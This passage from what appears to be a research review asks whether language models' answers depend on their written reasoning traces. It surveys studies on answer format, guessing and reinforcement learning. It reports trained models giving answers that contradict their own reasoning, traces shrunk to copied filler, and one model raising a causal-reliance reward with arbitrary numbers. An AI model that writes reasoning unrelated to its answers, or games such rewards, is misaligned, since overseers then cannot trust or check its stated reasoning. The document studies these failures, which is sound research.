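The method worked even with two options, the worst case for rewarded guesses by the calculation at the start of this section. On seven benchmarks of open-ended tasks, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8 points, compared with 37.5 after conventional training against a learned reward model and 32.7 before either kind of training. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.3 points over the conventional method, and a model without built-in reasoning gained only 0.5. The preference data alone don't explain the result, since training the 14-billion-parameter model directly on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, another standard method, brought it to just 33.8.

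A 50% guessing rate might do less harm here, for three reasons. The wrong option is a complete response to the same prompt, so a model can seldom rule it out easily. Zhang and colleagues also removed questions that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. And as long as sound comparisons lead to the right answer more often than poor ones, training still pushes the model toward sound comparisons, though with more noise.

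Training on the two-option questions alone also made the model's responses, meaning the text after the trace, very short, and they stayed short. A letter was enough to earn the reward. Zhang and colleagues corrected this by mixing in a small amount of conventional training, in which the model wrote full responses and a reward model scored them. They found more distinct reasoning steps per thousand words in the resulting traces than after conventional training, but they did not test whether the responses depended on those steps. The model learned to reason in order to choose between two finished texts, but then had to use that reasoning to write one. So even if its traces fully determined the letter in training, they might have much less influence on the text that a user reads.

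## The same problems trained with two answer formats

To isolate the effect of answer format, an experimenter would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one in each format, then tamper with their reasoning and measure how often their answers change. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) come closest to this in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. They trained one model on school mathematics problems with two answer options and another on the same problems with open numerical answers. During training, the two-option model's answers became less sensitive to tampering, while the other model's became more sensitive. But the reasoning they tampered with was not text, and the models learned from worked solutions instead of rewards.

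### Reasoning in hidden states

A language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses the latest one to choose the next token. COCONUT, the method that Jin and colleagues studied, instead feeds that hidden state back into the model as the next input, so the model can keep computing without generating text.

The model learns to do this in stages. It first trains on worked solutions in ordinary text, such as "33 multiples of 3; 20 multiples of 5; 6 of both; 33 + 20 − 6 = 47". Then the training program replaces the first step with two hidden states and trains the model to produce the rest of the solution from there. Later stages do the same to the second and third steps, which makes six hidden states in all. These states have no target of their own, so training shapes them only through the text that comes after them.

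Both models started as GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is very small by current standards. The problems came from an expanded version of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with about 386,000 training examples. In the open version, the model had to produce the number. In the two-option version, Jin and colleagues listed the right number and one wrong number as A and B, and the model had to produce the letter. They took the wrong numbers from an existing multiple-choice edition of GSM8K where they could. Otherwise, they used intermediate results from the solution or altered the right answer, for example by adding 10 or doubling it. The training settings were the same for both versions.

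At eight points in training, they overwrote all of a model's hidden states and let it answer. In the main test they used random noise of the same magnitude as the original states. As a control, they used the states that the model had produced for a different question. The table gives the share of answers that changed at the first and last of these points:

| Hidden states replaced with | Two options, epoch 4 | Two options, epoch 25 | Open number, epoch 4 | Open number, epoch 25 |
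|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 31.6% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 87.4% |
| States from another question | 33.3% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 93.2% |

The rates for the two formats are not directly comparable, because a two-option model that picks at random still gives its old answer half the time, whereas an open numerical answer almost never matches by chance. If we assume that every affected two-option answer became a coin flip, we can double the two-option rates to estimate how many answers were affected. Under noise, this gives 63% for two-option answers against 64% for open answers at the start, and 20% against 87% at the end. With states from another question, it gives 67% against 89% at the start and 23% against 93% at the end. The measure therefore explains some of the gap at the start, but a large gap remains at the end.

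The rise for open answers may have occurred because the later tests destroyed more of the model's reasoning, rather than because the model relied on it more. The model had two hidden states at epoch 4 and six from epoch 10 onwards. But the two-option model had the same increase in hidden states, and its answers changed less often.

The open-answer model's low accuracy can't fully explain the result. Its best checkpoint scored 35.6% on the validation problems, and a change from one wrong number to another also counts as a change. But only 12.6% of the final answers stayed the same under the noise, so even if all of those were right, about two thirds of the right answers must have changed.

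### Why two options might need less reasoning

The training was supervised, so every update pushed the models towards the right answer, whatever they would have guessed. Because they never sampled answers for a reward, rewarding lucky guesses can't explain the difference.

The accuracies suggest instead that the two-option problems were easier to answer without the steps. A model that solved 35.6% of the problems and guessed between two options on the rest would score 67.8%, but the two-option COCONUT model scored 86.8%. It could evidently recognise the right number on many problems where the open-answer model could not produce it, perhaps because the wrong number was too large or was only an intermediate result. Replacing written steps with hidden states also raised accuracy with two options, from 82.8% to 86.8%, but lowered it with open answers, from 44.6% to 35.6%. A model trained to give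 only the answer would test this explanation directly, but Jin and colleagues report one only for a different task.

That task is ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles built from statements of the form "Every A is a B". Each puzzle asks which of two categories something belongs to, so it also has two possible answers. Here the effect of noise fell from 13.9% of answers to zero. Jin and colleagues also changed one statement in each of 405 puzzles so that the other answer became correct. Between epochs 11 and 20, COCONUT's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of its right answers that switched after the change fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, so its answers had come to depend less on the statements that determined the solution.

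Having two possible answers is not enough to make a model ignore the argument, since results differed between runs that all used this format. The same decline appears on ProsQA and on two-option GSM8K, but a model that wrote its steps in text switched correctly 72.5% of the time on the same puzzles and stayed near that level throughout training. The decline in COCONUT came when hidden states replaced the written steps. When Jin and colleagues delayed one of these replacements by six epochs, the drop came six epochs later. When they gave each hidden state its own target, the first token of the category that the deleted step had reached, the final rate was about 30% instead of 10%.

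This also limits what we can conclude from the GSM8K result about written traces, which Jin and colleagues did not overwrite. They trained only one GSM8K model per format, so their error bars reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. They repeated the ProsQA run with two more random seeds and saw the decline again. The two GSM8K models also started from different checkpoints, since each had first learned to write out solutions in its own format. Jin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and warn that these differences, along with the choice of wrong options, limit how far the result can be attributed to answer format. The result is best read as evidence that a two-option version of a problem can make a model rely less on its reasoning.

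### Reinforcement learning on matched problems

In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) took problems from NuminaMath, a large mathematics collection with free-form answers, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write four wrong options for each. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in each format on 100,000 examples. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for style or layout. Because the problems were the same in both formats, any difference between the written reasoning traces came from the options and their effect on the reward.

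The two models' traces differed a great deal. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the model trained on free-form answers wrote "wait" 8.76 times per response, while the model trained on multiple choice wrote it 1.89 times. The multiple-choice model tended to lay out several approaches early, like a breadth-first search. The free-form model followed one approach and kept checking it, like a depth-first search. These habits carried over to Arena-Hard even though its requests have no option letters and looked like neither kind of training.

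Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasoning traces on six contrasts, such as whether the reasoning worked from the details up or from the general idea down. They measured the differences with Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups in standard deviations; about 0.8 or more is considered large. Changing the answer format produced values of up to 1.5, while changing the subject from mathematics to general knowledge, with multiple choice throughout, produced values below 0.2. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, nearly 85% of the multiple-choice model's traces worked from the details up, compared with about 15% of the free-form model's. Averaging the two models' weights in different proportions produced reasoning styles between the two.

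Counting words or sorting traces by style doesn't show whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In the counting problem from the first section, a model might write "wait, let me check the multiples of 3 again" five times and answer 47 regardless of what the checks showed. Another might write only "53 forgets the overlap, so B", and pick C if an experimenter removed that line. Only the second model's answer depends on its reasoning, even though the first model's trace looks more careful.

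The large change in style suggests, indirectly, that the traces affected the reward in at least one of the two runs, because an outcome reward shapes a trace mainly through the trace's effect on the answer. But that effect could have come from the traces' length alone. Lee and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens during training, and a response that is cut off before it reaches an answer gets no reward. The cap therefore favors finishing in time, whether or not the reasoning contributes to the answer. It could also affect the two formats differently, because a model that is running out of tokens can still pick a letter but can't easily guess a number.

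Two other experiments trained with GRPO on similar questions in different formats, and for the trained models both report only accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, worked with models that answer questions about images. They trained on multiple-choice questions or on versions rewritten without the usual choice of one letter, and tested on both kinds, averaging over four benchmarks:

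| Qwen2.5-VL model | Training | Multiple-choice tests | Rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | None | 36.6% | 21.3% |
| | Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% |
| | Rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| | Multiple choice | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| | Rewritten questions | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice scores but lowered scores on the rewritten questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that it teaches shortcuts tied to the options, but some of the gap may come from practice with a format. Where a question made no sense without its options, the researchers turned each option into a statement and asked for a list of true/false verdicts. The smaller model gained most from rewritten training on the EMMA benchmark, where about half of the rewritten questions have this form. It scored 18.6% there, compared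 with 3.1% after multiple-choice training.

The other experiment found a much smaller difference. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter text model once on a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions and once with the options removed. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 55.7% with the mixture and 56.9% with open questions only. They suggest that the gain came from no longer rewarding guesses, but they did not test whether the model's answers depended on its traces. A smaller change to the format had an effect of the same size. When the training questions were mostly multiple choice, accuracy was 54.5% if the model had to give only the letter and 53.3% if it also had to give the option's text. Akter and colleagues attribute this to their exact-match checker, which marked a right choice as wrong if the wording was slightly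 off. A difference of about one point can therefore come from how the checker treats an answer, without any change in how the model reasons.

No published reinforcement-learning experiment appears to keep the questions fixed, change only the answer format, and then measure how much the written reasoning drives the answers. Most of what such an experiment needs already exists. Someone could take two models like those of Lee and colleagues, cut or edit their reasoning traces, and count how often the answers change. They would have to allow for answers that match by chance among the options, as with the GSM8K rates above, and test each model in both formats to separate the effect of training from the effect of the test question's format.

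### Changing the format without retraining

In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (October 2026), Han, Kang and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model for business use in two answer formats. The model reads a company policy and a customer's request, then chooses one of seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact, looking something up or refusing. It gave its choice either as a JSON object, a short piece of structured text that other software can read, or as a single token. Both formats offer the same seven actions, so a blind guess does equally well in either. The comparison therefore tests how the answer is written, but not the effects of guessing and elimination that make multiple choice distinctive.

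On 300 test cases with unfamiliar policies, the model chose the right action this often:

| | JSON object | Single token |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| With reasoning | 85.3% | 88.0% |

Written reasoning raised accuracy by 15 to 17 points, and the answer format made no detectable difference. When the model did not reason, the test of 300 cases could have missed a difference of about four points in either direction. When it did reason, the formats differed by 2.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and the nine unreadable JSON answers counted as wrong are enough to account for the gap. One apparent format effect shrank when Han and colleagues had other models reword the scenarios. With the original wording and no reasoning, the model recognised 62.9% of the cases that called for a single lookup when it answered with a token and 50.6% when it wrote JSON. With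 the new wording, the gap was 2.6 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

On policies like those in its training data, the model did about as well with no reasoning and a single token (94.1%) as with reasoning and JSON (93.5%). The same two formats were used on the other cases, so reasoning probably helped there because the policies were new. The difference seems to come from the questions, as with Lanham and colleagues' multiple-choice sets. Han and colleagues also wanted to compare the formats more directly, by using the same trace with both.

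The experimenters couldn't hold the reasoning fixed while changing the answer format, because the instruction about how to answer also changed how the model reasoned. The median trace was 280 tokens long when the prompt asked for a single action name and 964 when it gave no instruction about the answer. When the experimenters froze a trace written under one instruction, the model could use it in only one of the formats. In one arrangement, 91% of the single-token answers and 0% of the JSON answers were correct. In another, the figures were 1% and 87%. These accuracies come from broken set-ups, so they don't measure how well either format works. They do show that the answer format can affect the trace before the model has written any answer, which makes the two difficult to vary independently.

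In a second attempt, Han and colleagues took the traces the model had written before its JSON answers and compared how probable each action was in the two formats. To check that this method could detect any influence of the trace, they added a wrong conclusion to the end of the traces. They had decided in advance to trust the method only if the model's choice followed the wrong conclusion at least 90% of the time. It did so 50% of the time with JSON answers and 10.3% with single-token answers, so they declared the test void.

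Those two numbers do not establish that JSON answers rely more on the trace. The traces came from the JSON set-up, so the single-token format was tested on text written under a different instruction. Also, a model that rejects a false last line may still be relying heavily on the trace, because everything before that line supports the original choice.

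## Forty puzzle tasks trained with and without written reasoning

In a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Yu and colleagues measured how far a text trace drives the answer after reinforcement learning, which no experiment in the previous section did. They used 40 kinds of puzzle, then trained the same model on the same puzzles without any trace. They did not compare answer formats, and because each puzzle has its own, the format changes along with the task. But the answers range from single numbers to whole grids, and most are hard to guess, so the results test whether a low guessing rate is enough to make a model use its reasoning.

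The puzzles come from ReasoningGym, a library of over 100 programs that each generate unlimited questions of one kind and check the answers. Its developers, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, say in *REASONING GYM* (2025) that they designed the tasks with large solution spaces, partly to make the reward harder to exploit. Yu and colleagues picked 40 tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was sometimes right before training, favoring tasks with many possible answers over yes/no tasks. They trained the model on 20,000 questions per task, using GRPO with eight rollouts per question and up to 1,024 tokens for the trace.

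### When the answer becomes likely

Their measure of causal reliance is called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). It tracks how likely the model's answer is at each point in the trace. For a trace of $T$ tokens, the experimenters cut the trace after token $k$, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer that it originally gave. The probability after the full trace is $p_T$. Then

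$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer or anything else, so

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = h\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{h(p)+h(q)}{2}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1. (Yu and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, all the values would be about 31% lower.)

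Take two invented four-token traces for the counting problem, both ending in the answer 47:

| Cut after token | Trace 1: probability of 47 | JS | Trace 2: probability of 47 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.621 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.205 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **CIR** | | **0.38** | | **0.003** |

The answer 47 becomes likely only after the model has written most of the first trace, but the model would have answered 47 almost regardless of what it wrote in the second.

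CIR averages over the whole trace, so it can be low even when the trace was useful. Suppose the first tenth of a trace raises the answer's probability from 5% to 95% and the rest only checks the result. The CIR is then about 0.07, although the model needed that first tenth.

A trace can also help a great deal and still get a low CIR if the answer is long, because $p_k$ is the probability of the entire answer. Suppose the answer is a grid of 25 zeros and ones, and the trace raises the model's confidence in each cell from 50% to 90%. The probability of the whole grid rises from almost nothing to only 7%, since $0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$, and the divergence is only about 0.04.

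### What a reader can get from the trace

To measure Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), the experimenters delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. GPT-4o-mini has to follow the trace exactly and report the answer it leads to, or say that it found none. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they don't, and a task's score is the average over many traces.

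In the counting problem, the trace "33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5, 6 of both; add the first two and subtract the third" scores 1 because it leads to 47 with or without the question. The vaguer trace from the first section, "count each list, then take away the overlap", scores 0 because it leads to 47 only with the question.

Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because a trace can pass it with steps missing. A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader made little difference. The changes in SR over training measured with the two readers had a correlation of 0.97.

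A trace can also pass by repeating the question, because the reader then has the question in both cases. A stricter version, SR−, removes both the answer and any paraphrase of the question from the trace. This matters most when SR is part of the reward, since a model could then earn reward by copying the question.

### What training did to the traces

Training raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, and SR fell on 63% of the other tasks. Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger gains in SR (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation with gains in CIR was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

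If the trace mattered on a task before training, it tended to matter afterwards too. The rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. The algebra in the first section predicts a pattern like this.

The 50-point threshold isn't sharp. On the hardest competition problems in MATH, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

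Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference between tasks with geometry and matrices. One ReasoningGym geometry question gives a triangle with corners A = (−1, −6), B = (4, 1) and C = (−7, 4), and asks for the orthocentre, the point where its three altitudes meet. A solution could go like this:

1. The side BC has slope −3/11, so the altitude from A has slope 11/3.
2. The side AC has slope −5/3, so the altitude from B has slope 3/5.
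3. The two altitudes meet at (7/23, −28/23), which rounds to (0.304, −1.217).

Each step produces numbers that the next step uses, and a small model is unlikely to reach the final coordinates in a single step. After training, the model's geometry traces contained such calculations, including slopes, line equations and a point of intersection, and both CIR and SR rose.

In the matrix task, the model must apply a list of operations to a small grid of numbers, such as removing a column, replacing every 8 with a 6 and mirroring the result. Accuracy improved here too, but the traces shrank to a restatement of the instructions. One trained model wrote that it needed to perform each operation step by step and listed the operations, but wrote no intermediate matrices. A reader could not work out the answer from that trace without the question, and the model's answer hardly depended on it.

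Some traces contained even less. After training on futoshiki, a logic puzzle similar to sudoku, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote only "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the instructions about where to put its reasoning.

The same task can have different outcomes in different runs. In an appendix on other models, Yu and colleagues describe a run in which both measures fell on the same geometry task, and the trace shrank to an instruction to use the formula for the orthocentre. They attribute this run to the 3-billion-parameter model, but that contradicts their main results. They probably meant the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which ended with low scores on most tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family ended with higher SR on more of them.

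The training algorithm doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers repeated the training with Dr. GRPO on five of the tasks, and the traces were much the same. For futoshiki and mini sudoku, the example traces from the two methods are nearly identical.

### Training the same tasks without a trace

A low CIR means that the trained model doesn't need its trace to reach its answers, but writing traces might still have helped it learn. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks with the same settings, but with a prompt that forced it to answer immediately.

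On tasks where the traces looked useless by both measures, with CIR and SR ending below 0.15, the models that wrote traces scored on average 5.3 points lower than the models that answered immediately. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the models that wrote traces scored 18 points higher.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the model can solve many of these tasks without written reasoning, so training can raise accuracy without shaping the reasoning trace. A model that guessed a legal 4×4 sudoku grid without using the clues would be right only about 0.3% of the time, because there are 288 such grids. A model that gets far more of them right with an empty reasoning trace must be working out much of the answer internally, or while it writes the grid.

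The result also shows that the Kimi Team's filter for removing questions that need no trace can miss some, because it tests the model before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues' models became better at answering without a trace during reinforcement learning, so a question that passes the filter could later stop needing a trace.

### Does the type of answer matter?

Yu and colleagues list all 40 tasks, but they don't sort them by answer type. For a later experiment they selected eight tasks on which both CIR and SR had ended close to zero. Sorting the tasks by what the model has to write gives this picture:

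| Type of answer | Tasks | Of these, among the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Grid or matrix | 7 | 5 |
| Number, fraction or coordinates | 13 | 2 |
| Word, string, list, formula or sequence of moves | 19 | 0 |
| Point on a Go board | 1 | 1 |
| Yes/no | 0 | – |

Tasks with grid answers stand out, possibly because a grid leaves room for work in the answer itself. To rotate a matrix, the model can copy one number at a time from the right place in the question, and a trace would only do the same copying earlier. If so, the answer is long enough to hold the reasoning, though a reader learns much less from a row of copied numbers than from a proof.

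The measures may also exaggerate the pattern. CIR tends to be low for long answers, as the 25-cell example showed. SR requires the trace to contain everything the reader needs, so a trace for a matrix task has to copy out the matrix, whereas a geometry trace naturally mentions the coordinates as it uses them. Since 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1, at least ten tasks with low causal reliance are missing from the right-hand column. Five grids out of seven justifies further study but doesn't establish that format has an effect.

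Tasks with short numerical answers differed in how much their traces mattered. Traces became more important for geometry and the MATH problems, but both measures ended near zero for counting the ones in the binary form of a number.

That counting task is easier to guess than its answer format suggests. In the library's easy setting, the numbers go up to 2,147,483,647, which takes 31 binary digits. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a model that always answers 15 will be right about 14% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess on a ten-option question. Guessing can't explain the grids, though, where the trace made just as little difference. A low guessing rate keeps a model from earning much reward by guessing, but the model can still find the answer without writing anything first.

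### Getting the model to use its trace

If a model can solve a task without a trace, it doesn't follow that a trace couldn't help. The eight tasks gave Yu and colleagues a way to check. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write clear worked solutions, as if teaching a student, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in them before reinforcement learning began. They left the final answers out of this stage. The scores at the end of reinforcement learning, read from their graphs, were approximately:

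| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. On the matrix task, the model now wrote out the matrix after each operation.

This complicates the explanation that the tasks don't need reasoning. Written steps could evidently help, but reinforcement learning alone hadn't found them. The model could earn some reward without a useful trace, and its early traces affected the answer too little for the reward to improve them. After it had seen a few good examples, its traces affected the answer enough for the same outcome reward to reinforce them. Even two examples raised SR considerably, which suggests that part of what the model lacked was the habit of writing out intermediate results.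 With hundreds of examples, it may also have learned how to solve the puzzles, so greater use of the trace may not explain the whole gain in accuracy.

The other remedy needs no expert solutions. Yu and colleagues added one of their measures to the reward for each rollout:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

To save computation, the researchers measured CIR at ten points in each trace instead of at every token. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 worked best of the values they tried. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other. Accuracy rose more slowly at first than with the ordinary reward but ended about the same. Three further runs with $\beta = 0.8$ gave similar accuracy. SR− also rose when they rewarded SR, so the models weren't merely copying the question.

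These rewards don't teach the model anything about the task, and they did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks it almost never got right to begin with. They also increase the reward for wrong answers. With $\alpha = 1$, a wrong answer after a sufficient trace gets the same reward as a right answer after an insufficient one.

Rewarding CIR carries another risk, because a model can raise CIR by delaying its answer. Unlike SR, CIR leaves the answer in the trace. If a trace is filler followed by a result that the model could not have predicted from the question, the answer becomes likely only at the end and CIR is high.

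One of Yu and colleagues' examples looks much like this. The task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate. After training with the CIR reward, the model wrote that it would fill in two lists, produced about 20 apparently arbitrary numbers for each, and gave 557 as the answer. No string of that length could need 557 swaps. The trace probably determines the answer, but it is useless to anyone checking the reasoning. Other examples are better, including the trace for a matrix problem, which works through each operation in turn. A reward for causal reliance still needs a check that the reasoning is sound, and neither CIR nor SR provides one.

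### Image classification and other tasks

Other researchers have found that models can learn as well or better without a trace. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, trained models that take both images and text. In their main experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model had to name what was in a picture, choosing from a list of class names. During ordinary reinforcement learning with a trace, its responses suddenly became much shorter at certain steps, just as the reward rose sharply. So the researchers also trained it to give only the class name.

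Average accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 62.2% before training to 84.4% after training without written reasoning and 81.3% after training with it. The model trained without written reasoning did better on nine datasets, tied on one and did worse on one. Training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, took 94 minutes without written reasoning and 1,587 minutes with it.

The lists contained 40% of each dataset's class names, so the chance of guessing correctly varied widely. EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, has ten classes and so four options per question, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes and so 400 options. Leaving out the trace raised the score by 8.6 points on EuroSAT and made almost no difference on ImageNet. Guessing doesn't seem to explain this difference, because the largest gain, 12.3 points, was on a set of car models with nearly 80 options. Recognising a car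 depends mostly on seeing it, and a small model may gain little from describing it first.

Li and colleagues also tried a third arrangement, in which the model answers first and explains afterwards. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it. The table shows accuracy on spatial questions (CVBench), picture puzzles (PuzzleVQA) and mathematics with images (MathVista and MathVision):

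| Test | Parameters | Trace, then answer | Answer, then trace | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 2 billion | 70.4% | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| | 7 billion | 80.4% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| PuzzleVQA | 2 billion | 52.5% | 64.7% | 70.9% |
| | 7 billion | 66.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| MathVista | 2 billion | 44.9% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| | 7 billion | 64.6% | 62.0% | 59.1% |
| MathVision | 2 billion | 16.5% | 14.8% | 13.5% |
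| | 7 billion | 21.7% | 21.7% | 18.1% |

On the spatial questions and puzzles, putting the trace before the answer never helped. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reasoning first can slow learning. In mathematics, however, the larger model benefited from traces, which fits Yu and colleagues' results for geometry and MATH.

The larger model's two mathematics results are also a reason for caution when comparing training with and without a trace. On MathVista, writing a trace before the answer gained 5.5 points over answering alone, and writing one afterwards gained 2.9. On MathVision, the two orders did equally well. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practising explanations during training, which changes the weights that also produce the answer. These differences of a few points between individual training runs could be noise. But if the effect is real, some of the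 18 points in Yu and colleagues' comparison may not reflect how much the answer depends on the trace. Their CIR scores are more direct evidence of that dependence.

Similar results exist for text tasks. *GenCLS++*, a 2025 paper on sorting texts into categories, reports that responses sometimes got shorter quickly during reinforcement learning and that including a rationale didn't seem to improve performance. *TongSearch-QR* (2025) trained models to rewrite search queries and found no gain from a separate reasoning stage. It suggests that this stage helps in mathematics and programming possibly because those tasks require answers in a specific format. Yu and colleagues' results count against this explanation, since ReasoningGym's grids and move sequences also have strict formats, and the reasoning traces often had no effect. A rewritten query is also free text, so the model can put some of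 its reasoning in the query.

Finally, Li and colleagues prompted the models to decide whether each question needed reasoning, and then either to reason before answering or to answer directly. The models began with a mixture of both, but each came to use a single approach throughout each task. On the mathematics questions, the 2-billion-parameter model came to answer directly and the 7-billion-parameter model to reason first, although both had trained on the same questions with the same answer formats.

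## Questions about images: answers that contradict the reasoning

Some contradictions between a trace and its answer are visible without cutting or editing the trace. In an example from the first section, a model reasoning about an image derived $X = -11$ and then gave 10 as its final answer. Jia and colleagues, who reported that case, counted how often such contradictions occur before and after reinforcement learning, separately for multiple-choice and open questions.

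They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and text, using GRPO and an outcome reward. The training questions came from ViRL, a collection of questions about images, and the test used 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A judge model checked whether each answer was consistent with the reasoning. If the answer was an option letter and the prompt gave that option's content, the judge used the content instead of the letter.

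The *inconsistency rate* is the share of responses whose trace does not support the final answer. The *correct-but-inconsistent rate* is the share that have this fault and are also right. For $N$ responses:

$$\text{IncR} = \frac{N_{\text{inconsistent}}}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{CBIR} = \frac{N_{\text{inconsistent and correct}}}{N}$$

| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent | Correct but inconsistent |
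|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,990 multiple-choice | Before | 51.8% | 5.88% | 2.36% |
| | After | 55.8% | 20.40% | 6.98% |
| 510 open | Before | 38.8% | 1.76% | 0.20% |
| | After | 44.7% | 14.71% | 3.14% |

On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by four points, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning fell slightly, from 49.4% to 48.8%. The entire net gain therefore came from correct answers that the written reasoning did not support. On open questions, about half of the gain came from such answers.

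The contradictions typically differ between the two formats. With options, the model settles on one option in its trace but boxes another letter, or it reaches a value that isn't listed and picks a nearby option. In the counting problem, for example, a trace might end at 49 and the model might then choose 47. Without options, the model derives one value and boxes a different one, such as another count or endpoint, with no new working in between.

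Jia and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the question type. Contradiction rates rose by similar amounts, 14.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 13.0 on open ones. But they varied the format only in the test questions, and the same model answered both types. The two types also came from different sources, since two of the five benchmarks are entirely multiple choice and nearly all the open questions come from two mathematics sets. The table shows that outcome-only training can produce contradictions in both formats, but not whether a model trained only on open questions would produce fewer.

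Some of the multiple-choice contradictions may be the judge's mistakes. The judge reads only text, and in some questions the options are drawings labelled A to D. If the trace concludes that the answer is the striped triangle and the model boxes C, the judge cannot check whether C is the striped triangle and may wrongly report a contradiction. It also sometimes mistakes a provisional answer for the trace's conclusion when the model revises that answer in only a few words. The missing drawings cannot explain the rise in contradictions on open questions, which have no lettered options.

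### Training on word problems

Jia and colleagues also trained the same starting model on either ViRL or GSM8K, the school word problems from an earlier section, and tested both versions on the image questions. After GSM8K training, inconsistency fell from 5.04% to 3.44% and accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%. After ViRL training, inconsistency rose to 8.24% and accuracy to 52.9%.

The difference could be an effect of format, since GSM8K's answers are all numbers. But GSM8K also has no images, covers only arithmetic, and probably suits a model that already writes out its sums, and any of these could explain the difference too. The main ViRL run ended at about 19% inconsistency, more than twice the rate here, so the result also varies a lot between runs.

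A simpler reason may be that the model almost never produced contradictions on GSM8K, so training had little to reinforce. In the training logs, the judge found contradictions in at most 0.4% of the GSM8K rollouts that the researchers inspected at each checkpoint, compared with 6.2% to 10.8% of the ViRL rollouts.

### Why contradictions become more common

An outcome reward strengthens a model's tendency to contradict its trace only if doing so increases the reward. After Jia and colleagues' main run, about 34% of the inconsistent multiple-choice responses were right, compared with about 61% of the rest. This gap suggests that contradicting the trace doesn't increase the reward, but contradictions may be more common on hard questions. The fairer comparison is between the boxed answer and the trace's conclusion on the same question.

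In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for four Qwen models trained on spatial questions, mathematics or picture puzzles. When the boxed answer and the trace's conclusion disagreed, the boxed answer was right more often. On PuzzleVQA, the picture puzzles from the previous section, 16.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses were inconsistent, and nearly four fifths of those had the right answer. The model evidently had some way of reaching the answer other than copying its stated conclusion. This fits the algebra in the first section, where an update can improve the answer using the question alone.

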